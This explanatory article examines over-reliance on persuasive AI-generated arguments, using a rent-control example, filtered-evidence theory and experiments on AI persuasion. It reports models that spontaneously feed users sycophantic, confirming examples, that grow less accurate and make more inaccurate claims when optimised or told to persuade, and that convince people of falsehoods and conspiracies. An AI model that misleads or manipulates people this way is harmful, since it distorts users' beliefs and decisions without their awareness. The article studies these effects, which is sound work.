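# Over-reliance on persuasive AI-generated viewpoints

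## What a simulated viewpoint is, and when reliance on it goes too far

Large language models are AI systems that produce text in reply to text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Besides answering questions, a model can argue for a position on request or speak in the role of a doctor, a voter or a sceptical colleague. A position it states in either of these ways is a simulated viewpoint, whether or not it matches the model's default answer. Over-reliance begins when a reader gives such a viewpoint more weight than its evidence warrants, or lets it replace a judgment the reader wanted to make.

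Suppose a user following a local debate about rent control asks a model to argue against it as a landlord would. The model gives a fluent, specific argument that owners who cannot raise rents sell or redevelop, so the stock of rental homes shrinks and everyone without a controlled lease pays more. The user finds this convincing. A week later, the user tells friends that rent control backfires, without mentioning that the argument came from asking a model for one side.

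Everything in the reply could be true, since the landlord's case has real support, but the user was mistaken to treat it as the whole case. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, studied a 1994 change in San Francisco's law. They found that landlords who came under rent control cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, partly by selling to owner-occupiers, and that rents across the city rose by 5.1%. An advocate for landlords would quote both numbers but leave out the findings that rent control made tenants nearly 20% more likely to stay at their addresses and brought large benefits to those it covered. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, reviewed the wider literature and found similarly mixed effects. Controls slow the growth of rents in the dwellings they cover but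 have a wide range of adverse effects elsewhere.

### Four outputs that look alike

The same chat window can return four quite different things about rent control, all in the same confident paragraphs:

- If the user asks whether rent control is a good policy, the reply is the model's default answer.
- If the user asks for the strongest case against rent control, the reply is a one-sided brief.
- If the user tells the model to be a landlord with twelve flats and asks what it thinks, the reply is the opinion of a persona, meaning a role that someone has given the model.
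- If the user asks for a discussion between a landlord, a tenant, an economist and a city councillor, the reply is a panel of personas, and one model writes every part.

The request in the example mixes a brief with a persona, as real requests often do.

A language model produces every viewpoint by the same process. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this process produces a character. The text typically opens with a description of whoever is replying, and the most plausible continuation is the sort of thing such a person would say, so a different description yields different opinions.

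A language model learns the characters it can simulate during training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge body of mostly human writing. To predict how a forum thread continues, it has to simulate the participants, including their goals and styles. A panel of personas draws directly on that ability. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that one character, the helpful Assistant, responds in the ways they prefer. The model answers as this character by default. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the personas to characters in the author's stories, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

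When someone argues a position well and at length, listeners usually take that as some sign that the person believes it, or has at least thought hard about it. This inference is unreliable for barristers and even less reliable for models. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. A model asked to "think of" an object only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, unless it has written an object down where the player can't see it. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. The landlord's convictions are likewise text that fits the request, and a request for a tenant's view would have produced equally firm convictions on the other side.

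Some evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that a prompt such as "argue as a landlord would" changes what a model says more than what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gave models historical personas such as Darwin and then applied truth probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Prompting made the larger of the two main models, Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions about its identity in character every time, but barely changed how it represented the truth. Even after further training on 300 in-character answers per persona, false claims that the character would have believed moved only 0.05 along a scale on which 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. When challenged, the model stood by such claims 14% of the time. A heavier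 form of character training raised those figures to 0.12 and 62%, so some role-play can have a larger effect on what a model represents as true. The researchers also acknowledge that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

The default answer differs in one respect, because developers try to make it something the model can stand behind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, from performative assertions, which both speakers know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own view. It counts persuasive essays and role-play as performative. It also forbids Claude to create false impressions through selective emphasis. So the same paragraph about shrinking supply could be honest as an essay the user requested but misleading as a reply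 to "is rent control a good policy?". The essay is honest because the user knew, when requesting it, that it would not be a direct expression of the model's view. The friends at dinner had no way to know that, and by then the user may have half forgotten it.

### Reliance, persuasion and manipulation

Reliance means letting an AI output change a belief, a decision or an action. It is something people do, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time.

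The usual definitions of good and bad reliance depend on whether the advice is correct. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance also reduces accuracy. In the experiments behind *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants missed an average of 13% of the possible gains in accuracy because they favoured their own judgment over the adviser's, even when no difference between the two justified it. Simply telling people to distrust AI would make them more prone to this error.

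These definitions work better for a diagnosis or a sum than for a view about housing policy, which depends partly on whose interests count for more. Over-reliance therefore also has to include letting an output replace a judgment the person wanted to make. By this standard, someone who meant to think through a ballot measure but instead repeats the landlord's brief has over-relied on the model, even if the brief's conclusion is right. Letting a model pick a film doesn't count if the person is happy to leave the choice to it.

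Persuasion can be good, because people ought to change their minds when they meet good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour and divides it by how it works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) instead reserves "persuasion" for reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that manipulation is often covert, so the target may not fully realise how or why their judgment is shifting.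 On any of these accounts, the practical test is whether the reader can see and check the reasons.

The landlord's case passes that test, because the user asked for it, knew whose side it took, and could have looked up the 15%. It can still mislead. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues more generally that rational persuasion can do harm when people lack access to all the important information. A brief written for one side leaves out some of that information by design, because it includes only evidence that favours that side. Users can therefore rely on it too much even when no one is manipulating them.

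### How researchers measure the effect

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it. Researchers record each person's answer before and after showing the advice. They need the first answer because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, they can't infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. People over-rely, in this design, when they abandon a correct first answer for wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside them. The AI improved their performance overall but also led them to overturn correct judgments at a rate of about 7%, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

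When answers are numbers, researchers can also measure how far people move. The standard quantity is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 80 and settles on 60, the weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

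The right weight to give advice depends on how good the advice is, so a high weight is not necessarily over-reliance. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) gives a formula for a person who combines their own estimate with the advice by Bayes' rule, and whose adviser makes independent errors. The weight on the advice should be r / (1 + r), where r is the variance of the person's own uncertainty divided by the variance of the adviser's errors. If the person and the adviser are equally precise, r is 1 and the weight is 0.5, which is why Bailey and colleagues treat meeting halfway as rational for independent, well-meant advice. If the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the person's own, r is 4, the weight should be 0.8, and the person in the example should have moved to 72. If the adviser's error variance is nine times the person's own, the weight should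 be 0.1, and even 60 was far too high. People can only act on the precision they perceive, so over-reliance is the amount by which the weight they give exceeds the weight the adviser's real precision would justify. It can't be measured from the final estimate alone, because the justified weight depends on that precision.

The ratio is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. For example, a person who goes from 40 to 45 after advice of 42 scores 2.5. Researchers often clip such values to between 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this may hide the true size of the effect.

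*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and they made about half of the suggested adjustment. Roughly 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's final choices. These numbers measure how much people relied on the advice, but they can't show whether half was too much, because no portfolio was uniquely correct. Still, it is uncomfortable that randomly assigned advice influenced how much risk people took on, with no detectable improvement in return for the risk.

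Researchers usually measure an effect on opinions by comparing how far attitudes move with the change in a control group. Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, talk to a model and rate it again, while the control group skips the conversation. If the first group moves 12 points and the control group moves 2, the effect is 10 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Simon puts the average shift in a large study from the UK's AI Security Institute at about 10 points. The meaning of the effect depends on the choice of control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs static cards that also favoured one side, so their comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

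Although attitude change is good evidence of influence, it is poor evidence of over-reliance, because people should change their minds when they learn something true. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because the shift may come from sound arguments, manipulative ones or both. Checking the arguments helps show whether the shift was justified. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which gives some reason to think that part of the shift was unjustified.

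When a question has no correct answer, researchers can't test for over-reliance by planting errors in the advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies people's messages by what they ask the model to supply. Users treat the model as an oracle when they ask it for an interpretation, judgment, decision or script on a subjective personal question, rather than for material to help them form their own. This method can detect people handing over their judgment, which accuracy measures miss, but it doesn't cover what happens after the message is sent. A request for a landlord's arguments is a request for material, and a sensible one for somebody who wants to understand the other side. The rent-control user gave up the judging later, away from the screen, so a record of prompts would not show it.

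## How much an argument written to order should count

When the rent-control user asked for a landlord's case, the AI was almost certain to produce a good one, whether or not rent control works. The user therefore learned very little about rent control from getting a good case. That is the main lesson of the theory of filtered evidence, meaning evidence selected by someone who shows only what favours one side.

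Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, set out the theory in two linked essays. *The Bottom Line* imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs hint at which one, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a "clever arguer", who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A "curious inquirer" lists the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because different signs would have changed it, whereas the arguer's depended only on who paid more. A user who types "argue against rent control as a landlord would" has likewise chosen the conclusion before the model starts writing.

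But the arguer's statements may all be true, and it seems wrong to ignore true statements. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, answers that listeners should update on the fact that this speaker chose to say this, which means asking what rule the speaker followed. Take a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker picked those flips:

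- If the speaker chose the three flips before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 89%.
- If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three to report, it is 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6%.

### The same case from an adviser and from a model

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of hearing this if the claim is true / chance of hearing this if it is false)

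Suppose the user thinks there is a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a proposed rent cap would shrink the local stock of rental homes. An adviser who is free to choose a side argues for the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the adviser argues for it, the user should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The new odds are 12 to 7, a probability of about 63%.

Now suppose the user tells a model to argue for the claim. It produces an equally good case with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false, because it writes fluently and can nearly always find supporting material in its huge store. The ratio is only 1.06, so the odds become 2.85 to 6.3, or about 31%. Even if the model's text matched the adviser's word for word, a reader who gave it the same weight would overestimate the claim's probability by 32 percentage points.

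Those probabilities are illustrative, but experiments give a rough idea of the real ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss some of them with an adviser. On the last question the adviser always argued against the person's answer, which meant arguing for the truth about half the time. GPT-5 persuaded people in 78% of cases when its assigned answer was true and 63% when it was false. For human persuaders, the rates were 65% and 33%. If these rates stand in for the chance of meeting a convincing case, the ratios of true to false are about 1.2 for the model and 2 for the humans. Someone at 30% should then move to about 35% after finding the model convincing, or about 46% after finding a human convincing.

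The difference in how much the two kinds of persuader gained from arguing for the truth was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The researchers had also dropped six questions on which models most often conceded to the other person, which may have removed some of the falsehoods that are hardest to defend. But in an earlier experiment they ran with GPT-4.5, true answers had no advantage, as the model succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones.

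*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that a Claude model beat paid human persuaders at steering people towards correct answers and DeepSeek v3 did not, but both did well against the humans when steering people towards wrong ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that models' ability to persuade people of false claims extends beyond quiz questions. As a model gets better at defending false claims, its skill in defending any claim should count less as evidence for that claim.

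### What still counts in a one-sided case

A fact remains true even if an advocate chose it. In Yudkowsky's example, the world's cleverest arguer may point out that the sun is shining, and it is still probably daytime. The landlord's case might include the 15% fall in rental supply that Diamond and colleagues measured in San Francisco. Once the user has checked that figure, it is evidence about rent control, regardless of why the model cited it. The user needs to check it because instructions to persuade tend to make a model's claims less accurate.

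Even a fact the user has checked should count for less if the model selected it to support a claim. Suppose that any one study has an 80% chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A supporting study picked at random would take the user from 30% to 63%, as the adviser did. But if there are 20 independent studies, there is a 99% chance that at least one supports the claim even if it is false, and a model told to argue for the claim will cite that one. Learning that a supporting study exists would then barely move the user from 30%. It helps to look for facts that would be hard to find if the claim were false. A review of the whole literature, such as Kholodilin's on rent control, is harder to cherry-pick than a study of a single city, though an advocate can still quote only half of its conclusions.

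A surprisingly weak case is informative too. In the example, the model fails to produce a good case with probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. Failure therefore halves the odds, and the user should lower their confidence in the claim from 30% to about 18%. A good case should raise it by only about one point, because the model is likely to produce one whether or not the claim is true.

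People who expect a speaker to show their best evidence count weak evidence against the speaker's side. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game in which a judge had to decide whether five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. A contestant could reveal one stick. Some contestants won if the judge decided the average was above five inches and others won if it was below, and the judge knew which. A six-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer", but a contestant with a nine-inch stick would surely have shown it. Among the 723 participants, the two-thirds who expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick moved away from the contestant's side after weak evidence, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The rest averaged 50.1.

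Inferring thin evidence from a thin case works less well when a model wrote the case. The evidence may be thin, or the prompt may have been short, or the model's training may have made it cautious about the topic. The number of points is even less useful. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky writes that a listener's confidence should rise with each point a clever arguer makes and then drop sharply at "therefore", because stopping shows that the arguer had nothing more to add. But a model told to give five reasons stops at five, however many good ones exist.

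None of this justifies dismissing arguments a reader dislikes as filtered, a habit that *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against. People who know a subject well enough to have taken a side have probably heard the best arguments for that side, so they can't assume that an opponent is leaving out facts that favour their side and that they haven't already heard. They have to deal with the uncomfortable facts the opponent presents. Filtered evidence is most dangerous for someone who is new to a question and hears only one side, as many people do when they ask a chatbot for a quick case.

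### Refusing to be moved

Many readers can neither refute a good argument nor spare the time to check it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends remaining unpersuaded in that situation. A friend in business had complained to him that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they would accept a conclusion once they accepted the argument for it. Alexander replies that for most people this inability is a useful defence.

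His main example is ancient history. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote its chronology around cosmic catastrophes, and was convinced. Then the rebuttals convinced him, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe authors persuaded him just as well, although their theories contradicted one another and at most one could be right. He concluded that in this field, feeling convinced by an argument was not a reliable sign that it was true, so he would keep to the view of professional historians even against arguments he could not answer. The title borrows a term from psychology for the behavior of animals that stop trying to escape after learning that nothing they do helps.

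On Alexander's view, the likelihood ratio is 1, because false arguments in the field convince him as often as true ones. Being convinced therefore shouldn't change his opinion. His ratio comes from the listener's limits, while the ratio near 1 for Yudkowsky's clever arguer comes from how the speaker produces arguments. Someone who asks a model to argue a position in an unfamiliar field has both problems.

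Refusing to be persuaded does the most harm when many of the arguments are sound. Suppose a model argues for 100 claims that a person currently rejects, 10 of which are true, and succeeds at the rates that Jones and colleagues found for GPT-5. If the person accepts every argument that convinces them, they gain about 8 true beliefs and 57 false ones, so refusing is clearly better. If 50 of the claims are true, they gain about 39 true beliefs and 32 false ones, so refusing would keep out more true beliefs than false ones. Jones and colleagues' results show both outcomes. In the experiment with GPT-5 and human persuaders, accuracy on the last question rose from 50% before the conversation to 61% after it, so people who refused to change their minds would have done worse. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

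So Alexander's rule makes sense for strange claims in fields the reader doesn't know, and he applies it mainly there, trusting his own reasoning on most other subjects. It is a bad rule for open questions, and a worse one for facts that take a minute to check. An argument the reader can't refute on an important matter is a reason to look something up, even if it is not yet a reason to change their mind.

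The harm is also collective. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will probably become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, and that arguments in general would then stop justifying the beliefs they produce. A careful reader would have to discount sound arguments too, because they would feel no different from unsound ones.

### When deferring to a model is reasonable

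A user can reasonably defer to a model on a question when the model is more accurate than they are on questions of that kind and is answering rather than arguing for a side.

The case for deferring rests on track records. Suppose a model is right on 90% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question and the user on 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the model will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. A user who overrules it on a hunch will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Some philosophers conclude that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons altogether, since mixing the two can only make the result less reliable. Lange (2025) rejects this view for AI systems in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Users can easily mistake a good record for infallibility, and if they drop their own reasons in favor of an opaque verdict,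 they are left with none.

Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system with a demonstrated advantage, but treat its output as one reason among others and withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has shown its reliability.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
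- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is better than complete replacement because it helps the user find some of the 7 disagreements, out of 34, in which they were right. A tenant who knows that the city exempted new buildings from its cap has such a reason if the model's answer assumed that the cap covers everything. A vague feeling that the model is wrong does not qualify. The standard is also demanding, and Lange thought that few systems then in use met it, though narrow, clinically validated tools for reading medical images were among those that came close.

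A model's track record on factual questions does not apply to arguments it writes to order. If a model answers housing questions correctly 90% of the time, that figure doesn't measure how often it is right when a user tells it which side to argue. In that case, its conclusion is right as often as the user picks the right side. The arguments are as fluent as the answers and appear under the same name, so readers easily extend their trust in the answers to the arguments.

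The accuracy condition is hard to check in daily use. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation accepted the next answer 67% of the time from a model that had been accurate and 21% of the time from one that had been wrong. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn which model to trust. Published tests on similar questions are a better guide to a model's accuracy than a feeling that it has been helpful.

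A model can also argue for a view without being asked to, by supplying evidence that fits what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically why this misleads even a perfectly rational person. The person's beliefs converge on the truth if the model draws its examples from the world at large. But if the model draws them from the person's own hypothesis, and the person thinks they come from the world, each example increases confidence in that hypothesis. Averaged over many such people, beliefs get no closer to the truth.

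In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was "even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A model that offers 8, 10, 12 then seems to confirm the guess. Among people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and confidence in their answers fell by an average of 57 points out of 100 between the first round and the last. Among people who saw sequences from GPT-5.1, which had no special instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5 points. Every sequence fitted the true rule, so checking them individually would not have exposed the problem. The task was abstract and had low stakes, but it suggests that asking a model a neutral question, such as "what does rent control do to supply?", is safer than asking a leading one, such as "rent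 control shrinks supply, doesn't it?"

### Arguments that add no evidence

Unlike the filtered cases so far, the arguments studied in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) contain no evidence. The researchers took the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and had GPT-4o write a case for and a case against each answer. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the case for it, the case against it or both. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 they had collected earlier without arguments.

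One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. The argument for this answer is that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it is that people in many households share them. Both points are true and common knowledge, but neither gives any information about the person in the question.

The ratings still changed. The table shows the average change on the five-point scale. In each cell, the first number is for questions about social situations and the second is for questions about general common sense.

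| Argument shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

The arguments against correct answers had the largest effect. For social situations, they lowered the average rating of correct answers to 2.72, slightly below the 2.81 that wrong answers received with a supporting argument. A model could therefore erase people's preference for the right answer on questions they could judge well themselves.

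Arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings too. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that listeners expect speakers to say as much as is needed and no more. If someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners may infer that it is at most plausible. This resembles the weak evidence effect in the stick game, where a weak argument counted against the side it supported. The drop in ratings could also be partly an artefact, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other raters.

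That doubt doesn't affect the comparison between arguments for and against, because both sets of ratings were new. People rated the same answer between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher after reading the case for it than after reading the case against it. The only difference was which side the researchers had asked GPT-4o to take.

The raters may have been right to change their judgments somewhat, because people don't have everything they know in mind at once. A reminder that many people share bedrooms can improve a judgment that overlooked this, even if the rater already knew it. But a reminder chosen to favour one side makes only one possibility vivid, and the reader can easily mistake vividness for likelihood. Checking the facts doesn't prevent this mistake, because the facts are true. The reader has to ask how common the circumstance is, and what someone arguing the other way would have brought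 to mind.

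## What makes AI-generated arguments convincing

Reminding readers that people share bedrooms can shift their judgment, but most AI-generated arguments are full of figures, studies and named places. These apparent facts seem to persuade readers more than emotional appeals or tailoring do.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two established techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences in a sympathetic conversation. Giving the model personal information about the listener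 added less than half a point. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

When another team, led by Lin, stopped chatbots from using facts and evidence in conversations about elections, the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

### Beating the debaters

Until recently it was unclear whether any of this made AI more persuasive than a capable human. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and people across earlier studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder test, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text for a median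 of 14 minutes, without knowing whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than that. Random laypeople moved them by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. No individual clearly beat the AI. The best single estimate for a human was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

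The most obvious difference was volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than one second. In one attempt to close this gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coached debaters reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

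The researchers also capped the AI at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. The cap also reduced claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by only about half as much, and they found the capped AI more human.

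The AI also increased charitable donations in a separate experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. Most of the effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also become undetectable.

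### What the number of claims explains

In the 2026 experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The link was weaker but still strong in the 2025 experiments, where claim density explained 44% of the variation across all conditions and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

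These are correlations between averages, and the groups differed in more than their number of claims. Capping the AI was an experiment, but it changed length, speed and claim density together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Another comparison suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation for each debater, a rise of 54%, which implies that coached debaters made fewer than five. The capped AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters were also persuading people in some other way.

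The experiments that added or removed facts provide stronger causal evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly chose which conversations got the instruction to use evidence, and those conversations were more persuasive. When Lin's team removed the evidence, persuasion fell. Together these results are strong evidence that factual content persuades. They show less clearly whether increasing the number of claims is itself persuasive.

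If the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between several possible reasons. Each claim might add a little to the overall effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point that a particular reader cares about. Or readers might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it. The first two are compatible with fairly careful reading. The last is the most troubling for over-reliance, because a model can lengthen the list for either side of almost any question.

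An emphatic style seems to matter less than the claims. An earlier comparison with paid human persuaders attributed part of a model's advantage to words of strong conviction, such as "completely". In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, but it also hedged less. Adjusting for both differences did not reduce its advantage.

### The same features in ordinary advice

Most people consult chatbots for information or advice, and nobody has told the model to persuade them. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in conversations of this kind. They turned 40 Reddit posts about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge into questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. The simulated users responded in 15 styles, such as venting, arguing and asking for facts. For comparison, half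 the conversations used a prompt that told the model to be persuasive.

The models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns, although they weren't instructed to persuade. Of 372 highly upvoted human replies to the same Reddit posts, 63.4% used at least one. The most common technique was "logical appeal", or step-by-step reasoning, which appeared in 69% of the models' turns and 23% of the human replies. People used negative emotions and personal experience more than the models did.

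The figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds because the list of 40 techniques is so broad that it would be difficult to answer a question helpfully without using one. For instance, an explanation of how nicotine patches ease withdrawal counts as a logical appeal. The labels are also rough. They came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models in the audit, and its precision was only 58.3% when checked against two human experts. Because the users were simulated, the audit could not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

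Readers may not be able to rely on style to tell advice from advocacy. When prompted to persuade, models used logical appeals only slightly more often, in 77% of turns. Questions and comments that encouraged users to think for themselves changed more clearly, falling by about 18 percentage points to 3.7% of turns. Someone who asks whether rent control works and someone who asks for the landlord's case would both get orderly reasons and figures, but the second would probably get fewer questions back.

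### Persuasive claims and accurate claims

A fact-filled argument deserves more weight than a vague one if its facts are right. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy dropped when models were told to use facts and evidence. With a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The number of claims per conversation also rose from fewer than ten to more than 25, so the number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation rose from about two to more than nine.

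Some training methods had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. In openly available models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The newer of two GPT-4o releases was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

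The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of this extra persuasiveness rather than its cause. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. So a model can be persuasive without making false claims, and developers might be able to remove falsehoods without losing much persuasive power. Until they do, readers remain at risk of being misled, because false claims were no less persuasive than true ones.

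Participants in the 2026 experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the differences in persuasion, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. It is hard to blame participants for missing the inaccuracies, because checking 37 claims at a minute each would take more than half an hour, over twice as long as the typical conversation.

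### Arguing for conspiracy theories

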